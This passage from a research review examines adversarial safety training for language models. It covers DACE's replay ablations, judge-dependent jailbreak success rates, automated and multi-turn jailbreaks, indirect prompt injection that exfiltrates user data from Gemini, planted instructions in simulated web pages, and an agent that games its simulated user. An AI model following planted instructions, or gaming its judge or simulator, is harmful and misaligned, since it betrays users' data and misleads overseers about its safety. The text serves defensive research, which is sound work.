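The most direct evidence about forgetting comes from versions of DACE with one part missing. For each version, Yu and colleagues replayed 4,000 attacks that entered storage around step 100, 200 or 300 against the final defender from the same run. The last column gives the success rate of adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. All results are for Qwen2.5-7B, with one run per version.

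| Version | Cells filled at the end | ASR, attacks from step 100 | ASR, step 200 | ASR, step 300 | ASR, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| Without replay | 99.1% | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Without the coverage reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| Without the attacker's warm-up | 95.0% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

Replay and the coverage reward seem to address separate problems. Without replay, the oldest attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as in the full system, but the attacker still filled nearly every cell. When the coverage reward was removed instead, the attacker filled only about a third of the cells, while the success rate of old attacks rose by just two to four points.

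The pattern by age is better evidence of forgetting than the ratio of 3.4. Attacks from step 100 should be easier to refuse than attacks from step 300, which had to succeed against a better-trained defender. Without replay, however, the step-100 attacks succeeded about twice as often as the step-300 attacks. $F$ might not show this forgetting, because it is negative even without replay if the step-100 attacks succeeded more than 24.5 percent of the time when they entered storage.

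But the version without replay may never have learned to refuse many of these attacks. Attacks that succeed during the attacker's 15-step stage go into storage, and the defender trains on them only through replay. Most stored attacks probably come from that stage, because the attacker rewrites each request four times there and only once in the defender's stage. Yu and colleagues would need to retest the same attacks shortly after storage as well as at the end to separate forgetting from incomplete learning. Each version also faced attacks from its own attacker, so differences in the attacks may account for part of the gap.

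The WildJailbreak column suggests that replay and the coverage reward work much better together. MAGIC's rate is 19.8 percent. Adding replay alone lowered it by 2 points, giving MAGIC's attacker the grid alone lowered it by only half a point, and adding the grid and the coverage reward without replay lowered it by about 4. Adding all three lowered it by 13, so replay accounted for about 9 points when the grid and the coverage reward were already in place. A plausible reason is that replaying attacks helps more when they differ from one another.

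### Saved attackers against saved defenders

Yu and colleagues also tested attackers from each round against defenders from each round, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Every attacker did worse against later defenders, which is the opposite of what forgetting would produce. At most 1.9 percent of attacks succeeded when a defender faced an attacker from an earlier round, compared with 1.6 to 3.4 percent when both came from the same round.

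These rates are lower than the 7 to 8 percent for stored attacks because the saved attackers write new attacks, most of which would never have worked. Every stored attack has succeeded at least once, so the stored attacks are a harder test of whether the defender has kept what it learned.

The matrix is good evidence that DACE's defender doesn't broadly lose its resistance to earlier attackers, but without a matrix for the version without replay, we can't tell whether replay is the reason. A loss confined to a few cells could also be missed in the averages. If the test used the benchmark's usual 320 requests, 1.9 percent is only six requests.

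### The advantage over MAGIC depends on the judge

On Qwen2.5-7B, DACE's advantage over MAGIC on WildJailbreak was much larger than the variation between training runs. Over three runs each, the average attack success rate was 6.9 percent for DACE and 19.7 percent for MAGIC, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.6 points. DACE's defender complied with 94 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, about the same as MAGIC's. On Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods were nearly level on WildJailbreak, at 7.5 percent for DACE and 7.6 percent for MAGIC, but DACE's defender answered 92.0 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 88.8 percent for MAGIC's.

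Qwen3Guard scored these tests and also supplied the reward during training, so the defender may have learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard rates safe but other judges would rate unsafe. Yu and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the same models with two other judges. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak.

| Judge | Before training | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
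| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

DACE still leads with every judge, but its lead ranges from 21 points with WildGuard to half a point with GPT-4o, which could easily be chance on 2,000 prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates in their main results do not hold with other judges. They say the margin over MAGIC does hold, which is true of most comparisons but not of this one. Across six tests, two models and both alternative judges, DACE had the lower success rate in 22 of 24 comparisons.

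The choice of judge also matters for the matrix of saved attackers and defenders. On plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard labelled 0.9 percent of the DACE defender's answers unsafe, while GPT-4o labelled 12.2 percent. If Qwen3Guard also scored the matrix, another judge might have found more failures where the reported rates are below 2 percent.

### Automated attackers and longer conversations

In the tests with automated attackers, GPT-4o judges the answers, and the attackers use search methods that were absent from training. Each figure is the share of 320 HarmBench requests that got an unsafe answer in a single run.

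| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC | Qwen2.5-7B, DACE | Qwen2.5-14B, MAGIC | Qwen2.5-14B, DACE | Llama-3.1-8B, MAGIC | Llama-3.1-8B, DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 13.4% | 12.2% | 6.3% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 5.6% |
| GCG | 11.3% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 7.5% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| PAIR | 25.3% | 17.8% | 21.9% | 12.5% | 20.9% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 35.6% | 33.4% | 30.6% | 25.6% | 24.7% | 10.0% |
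| AutoDAN | 24.4% | 22.2% | 18.1% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 7.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 54.7% | 42.8% | 30.3% | 22.8% | 26.6% | 22.8% |

DACE has the lower rate in all 18 comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B, four of the six gaps are about two points or less, within the sampling error for 320 requests. Most of the gaps on Llama are much larger. Since GPT-4o was not the training judge, these results are stronger evidence for DACE than the near-zero rates from Qwen3Guard.

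AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 23 to 43 percent of requests. Because it accumulates strategies, it resembles a determined attacker more closely than a fixed set of prompts does.

DACE's grid describes single prompts, so it doesn't cover attacks that spread a request over several turns. Yu and colleagues tested DACE against such attacks, using X-Teaming to try ten strategies on each of 158 requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with DACE lowered the share of requests for which at least one strategy succeeded from 94.9 to 79.1 percent, compared with 85.4 percent for MAGIC. The share of individual strategies that succeeded fell from 50.7 to 37.5 percent with DACE.

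If each strategy had an independent 37.5 percent chance of success, at least one of the ten would have worked on about 99 percent of requests. The successes must therefore cluster, so that the defender resists all ten strategies on some requests and few of them on others. Some of the defender's training carried over to conversations, but an attacker with ten strategies would still succeed on about four requests in five.

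### After an attack leaves the pool

Removing an attack saves computation, since GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt that the defender always refuses. But DACE also stops testing the attacks it removes, so, like Safety Self-Play, it can miss one that starts working again. A removed attack's success rate could climb from 5 back to 50 percent without changing any estimate in the pool, unless the attacker happened to write that attack again.

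Yu and colleagues argue that a safe label is never permanent, because the counts decay and the estimates for older attacks become less certain. This applies only to attacks still in the pool. They also point out that removing an attack leaves its cell in the grid, so the attacker keeps writing attacks for that cell.

The second argument has some force, since removing an attack lowers the cell's count and can raise the reward for refilling it. However, a cell is much broader than an attack. The category of non-violent crimes includes fraud, arson and hacking, and any role play about any of them counts toward the same cell. In the example with 1,000 stored attacks, a cell that drops from 20 attacks to 19 still earns the attacker no coverage reward. Even when the reward brings the attacker back to a cell, the attacker may write something quite different from the attack that the defender has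 stopped refusing.

DACE could keep removed attacks in a separate list and retest a random sample of them each round. Testing 100 attacks, with four answers each, would take 400 answers, compared with the 5,760 the defender already gives during its own stage. Any attack that succeeded could return to the pool with counts of (1, 0).

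## 2025 and 2026: simulated users compared with real adversaries

An attack generator is a kind of simulated user, a language model that plays the person talking to the defender. Retesting the generator's old attacks can show whether the defender still resists them, but people who attack a released model may have different goals, phrase their requests differently and keep trying for longer. A schedule directs training towards the weaknesses that simulated users find, so it matters how closely those users resemble real attackers.

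### A high score or a usable answer

An attack generator succeeds when a judge gives the answer a bad enough safety score, but a real attacker needs a useful answer. For example, Yun and colleagues list the tetanus question as a successful attack, even though its answer would not help an attacker.

The two goals are closer when an attack has a result that a program can check. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) study attackers who hide instructions in material the model retrieves, such as an email the user wants summarized. In the main scenario, the attack succeeds only if Gemini produces a correctly formatted function call that sends the user's private information to the attacker. The researchers recommend testing the attacks that real adversaries would find most attractive, especially cheap ones that work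 against many users at once.

Real users also have aims that a list of harmful requests may leave out. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) sorted 609 conversations with Luda, a Korean social chatbot that plays a college student. Users had posted the conversations on a fan forum.

| Purpose of the conversation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test, just casual conversation | 300 | 49% |
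| Testing the technology | 109 | 18% |
| Checking the chatbot's reaction to social issues | 70 | 11% |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Extracting private information | 20 | 3% |

Taming means shaping the chatbot's responses to suit the user's preferences. A generator that rewrites one harmful request at a time would probably never produce an example of it. The shares don't measure ordinary traffic, because fans chose which conversations to post and Luda was built for companionship. They are better evidence of the variety of real attempts than of how common each kind is.

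### Wording and persistence

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. The largest one covered here is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The same AI agent served all of them.

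For each behaviour, such as politeness, they compared the simulator's value $M$ with the human value $H$ using

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100 .$$

If 10 percent of human messages and 30 percent of simulated ones contained polite phrases, the score would be 50. The table gives average scores for each group of behaviours, and scores for agreement on success rates and survey ratings. The first column compares groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic ceiling.

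| What they compared | People with people | DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall | Highest score in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Information given per turn | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
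| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The agent succeeded at similar rates with simulators and with people, but the simulators differed from people in style. Zhou and colleagues found them too uniform, too cooperative, and too quick to give all their information at the start. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and four models trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 47 and 67 overall.

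*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more favourably that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. The two findings are compatible if the purpose is to estimate an average success rate. Wording matters more in safety training, because a small change in a prompt can determine whether the defender refuses.

It is partly conjecture that attack generators share the faults of simulated customers, though the narrowing that Tava measured supports the claim that they share the uniformity. The human customers were paid participants following instructions, so someone trying to recover their own money, or to get help with a real fraud, might differ from a simulator even more.

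Real users also pushed back when the agent made a mistake, while simulated users tended to change course quietly. If attackers are similarly persistent after a refusal, a test that allows only one attempt will miss much of the danger. Persistent attackers can also build on earlier answers. Multi-turn attacks still got past DACE's defender on most requests.

### An agent that learned its simulated user

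A model that trains with one simulated user can learn that user's habits. In March 2026, Zeng, Lu and colleagues tested this in *LOGIGEN* with agents that carry out tasks such as booking business travel. They measured success at tasks, not refusal of harmful requests.

They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, in one version at a temperature of 0.1 and in the other at 1.0. Temperature controls how much a model's wording varies. The model picks each possible next word with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $z_i$ is its score for that word and $T$ is the temperature. A word that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1.0 and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. The low-temperature customer therefore says nearly the same thing each time in the same situation.

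The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards and improved faster. It also kept its high scores in tests where DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the high-temperature customer earned less during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. Zeng and colleagues plot these scores without stating the values.

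They call this user-simulator hacking, and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves fit that explanation but don't show that the agent learned such phrasings. It could instead have adapted to how DeepSeek describes problems, without exploiting anything. In both cases, the agent that generalizes worst would have the highest training reward.

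The same risk applies to the paper's headline result, a 79.5 percent success rate for the main 32-billion-parameter agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, although training used the more varied setting.

For refusals, the corresponding failure would be a defender that recognizes the opening its attacker uses most often instead of the harmful request. This is conjecture, but a developer can easily check it by having a different model write the test attacks, as Yu and colleagues do for DACE.

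### Robustness measured in a simulated web

The environment can be simulated too. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) trained a web agent with 4 billion parameters to fill in forms on pages that another model, WebWorld-14B, generates. After each of the agent's actions, WebWorld predicts how the page would change. An attacker can have WebWorld add one planted instruction per task, such as an order to click a forbidden reset button. A judge model then decides whether the agent completed the user's task.

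In the first stage of training there are no attacks. A model writes tasks and earns a reward based on the share $p$ that the agent completes:

$$q(p) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| .$$

The reward is highest for tasks that the agent completes half the time, and a penalty discourages repetition. In the second stage, an attacker receives a reward when its planted instruction turns a successful run into a failure. After the first round, which has no earlier attacks to draw on, the agent trains on a fixed mixture of 50 percent fresh attacks, 25 percent attacks from earlier rounds and 25 percent clean tasks.

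This form of replay keeps the old attacks but discards the old results, so the agent must face each attack again. As in MAGIC, an attack that the agent always resists doesn't affect the update, but it becomes useful again if the agent starts to fail against it. Safety Self-Play and DACE would have deleted many such attacks by then.

The table shows the share of 150 tasks that the agent completed, in percent, with and without attackers saved from each round.

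| Test | Before the attack stage | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| Attacker from round 1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Attacker from round 2 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 | 54.9 |
| Attacker from round 3 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 54.7 |

Later rounds didn't weaken the agent against the first attacker, so there is no sign of forgetting. But Hashmi and colleagues ran no comparison without replay, and they acknowledge that they haven't isolated replay's effect. Many of the differences are also about as large as the variation between test runs.

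Kimi-K3, a large model that took no part in training, was a stronger attacker and did much more damage. Against it, the original agent completed 23.0 percent of tasks and the final agent completed 30.7 percent. Almost all of that gain was present after the first round of attacks. Some of it may have come from the earlier stage without attacks, which alone produced two-thirds of the total improvement against the saved attackers. Hashmi and colleagues didn't test the agent from the end of that stage against Kimi-K3, so its contribution to this gain is unknown.

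All the attacks took place in the simulated web, so it is unknown how much robustness carried over to real pages. The browser test used agents from the first stage, without attacks, on the benchmark's own pages. The share of forms submitted correctly rose from 25.6 to 44.4 percent, so skill at the tasks did carry over. The same two agents had scored 74.9 and 79.3 percent in the simulated web. WebWorld accepted badly formed actions that a browser rejects, and the judge sometimes accepted wrong answers.

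WebWorld also changes the attacks by softening or dropping requests that would look implausible on the page, whereas a browser displays whatever the page's author wrote. The trained attackers specified exact text to mark their instruction, but that text appeared in fewer than 0.5 percent of runs, compared with 72 to 81 percent for Kimi-K3. The trained attackers still lowered the agent's success rate, but the pages that did so may have been quite different from those a real attacker would write.

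### What the attacker controls and knows

A real adversary usually controls only part of what the model reads. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who can plant text in retrieved material but can't write the user's request and doesn't know the private information in advance. The attacker may know what users commonly ask, and can query the model and see its answers, sometimes with estimates of their probabilities. The ideal planted text $x$ then maximizes the average success over users the attacker has never met:

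$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[\,S(u,d,x)\,\big] .$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the private information, and $S$ equals 1 if Gemini sends that information to the attacker and 0 otherwise. Real attackers don't know how $u$ and $d$ are distributed, so in practice they also have to rely on simulated users, optimizing the text on invented examples of $u$ and $d$.

The attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) has much more control. It writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return. This lets one attacker cover six categories of attack, including planted instructions, misleading tool descriptions, misinformation and jailbreaks in the user's own request. It may also produce attacks that work only because the request and the planted text happen to fit together, which someone who controls only an email couldn't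 arrange, though this is conjecture.

The defender, Qwen3-8B, earns one reward for staying safe and another for meeting the legitimate part of the request. Attacks don't all count equally in training. For a group of tasks built from the same seed, let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task $i$, and $\bar\sigma$ the average for the group. The weight of the task is

$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_k|\sigma_k-\bar\sigma|} .$$

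If three tasks had standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2, and $\lambda$ were 0.5, their weights would be 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Training therefore concentrates on tasks where the defender's results are inconsistent, much as AdvSim2Real's task-writing model favours tasks the agent completes half the time.

The table compares the original model with one trained against a fixed attacker and one trained against an attacker that kept learning. Lower scores are better on all four benchmarks.

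| Benchmark | Original | Fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (ASR) | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm (harm score) | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo (ASR) | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MCP Security Bench (ASR) | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |

A learning attacker has a large advantage on AgentHarm but a negligible one on AgentDojo, which tests planted instructions. Part of the gain comes from the weights, since without them the attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench was 22.9 percent.

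Wang and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training against each other. Later defenders did better against every attacker, even though the training algorithm stores no old attacks. The final attacker succeeded 93 percent of the time against the original model and 50 percent against the final defender. This is some evidence that training against a broad range of attacks can limit forgetting without replay, although the results are averages over six categories. They caution that better benchmark scores do not establish safety in every deployment, because the risk depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

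Knowledge of the subject is harder to simulate. A fraudster who already has a victim's details needs less help from the model than a generator asks for when it starts from a one-line request for help with fraud. None of these experiments measures how much this difference matters.

### Attackers who adapt after release

A released model's weights may stay the same for months while attackers keep learning about it. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. Google therefore tests past, current and future versions of Gemini with attacks that adapt to the defence. Testing past versions helps measure forgetting. If a new attack succeeds against both the old and the new model, the attack has probably improved, but if it succeeds only against the new one, the model may have lost some of its earlier resistance.

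Google used what it learned from attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably hurting its performance on other tasks. They consider it insufficient alone, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend further protection in the software around the model. This is Google's account of its own product, although the conclusion is not especially favorable to it.

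Hashmi and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that attackers who optimize against a trained model can defeat defences trained on fixed attacks. They also cite *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which uses self-play to train an automated attacker against defenders that are learning at the same time.

Whether people or automated attackers are stronger probably depends on how much time and money each side has. A program can try thousands of variations for little money, while a person may notice why the model refused and change the whole approach. This is conjecture, but the results with Kimi-K3 suggest that any comparison would depend heavily on which program is used. Kimi-K3 reduced the original web agent's success rate to 23 percent, while the attackers trained for the purpose reduced it only to 48 percent.

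### The share of harmless users

Self-RedTeam and AgentSafeEvo both start from equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, and AdvSim2Real uses 25 percent clean tasks. A real service presumably has a much higher share of harmless conversations. Even on a fan forum where people showed off their experiments with the chatbot Luda, about half the conversations involved no test.

Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks. If further training lowers the attack success rate from 10 to 5 percent but raises over-refusal from 2 to 3 percent, it prevents five harmful answers and turns away about 1,000 more harmless users. That could be worthwhile if the attacks seek help with a biological weapon, but not if they seek mild insults. Training on equal shares of attacks and harmless conversations may still make sense, because the model needs enough attacks to learn from, but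 the developer should use realistic shares when judging whether training improved the model.

### Weighting attack types by real use

Attack success rate (ASR) alone can be a poor guide to which attack type to train against. Suppose type A succeeds 40 percent of the time in simulation but makes up only 1 percent of real attacks, while type B succeeds 10 percent of the time in simulation and makes up half of real attacks. If the simulated rates hold for real attackers, every 100 real attacks will include an average of 0.4 successes from type A and 5 from type B. A schedule based on the highest ASR would train on A, even though B causes 12.5 times as many failures.

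A developer could instead rank attack types by their contribution to the expected harm per attack,

$$H = \sum_j q_j\,a_j\,h_j ,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of real attacks that belong to type $j$, $a_j$ is the attack success rate and $h_j$ is the average harm from a success. CAS already accepts an importance weight for each type, which could be the product of $q_j$ and $h_j$.

The harm term can reverse the ranking. If one success with type A does more than 12.5 times as much damage as one with type B, A takes priority even though it is rare. This is quite possible if casual users mostly try B to get rude jokes, while the few people who use A want help with a serious crime. Estimates of harm are uncertain, though, and the ranking may depend more on them than on anything the developer can measure.

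The frequencies are also uncertain, because counting real attacks depends on classifying conversations correctly. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the user's purpose correctly in only 38 percent of the Luda conversations. It often mistook casual conversation for a test. Such errors matter most when attacks are rare. If 1 percent of conversations are attacks, and a classifier flags 90 percent of the attacks and 5 percent of the harmless conversations, about 85 percent of the flagged conversations are harmless.

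Attackers can also switch to whichever attacks still work. Suppose the developer trains only on type B and cuts its success rate from 10 to 1 percent, while A stays at 40 percent. If attackers didn't switch, successes from the two types would fall from 5.4 to 0.9 per 100 attacks. But if half of the type B attackers switched to A, there would be 26 attacks of type A and 25 of type B, with about 10.7 successes in total, nearly double the number before training. The result would be worse than no training if even about 12 of the 50 type B attackers switched.

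This resembles the choice between Tramèr and Boneh's average and worst-case rules. Weighting by frequency makes sense for users who stumble into a weakness or copy a familiar trick, since they are unlikely to search for another. Against people who try one attack type after another, the most successful type matters even if it is rare today. Most services presumably face both groups, so a developer could weight most of the training by frequency and harm and reserve a fixed share for the types with the highest success rates. The developer would need to recount the frequencies after each release, because the old counts come from attacks on the previous model.
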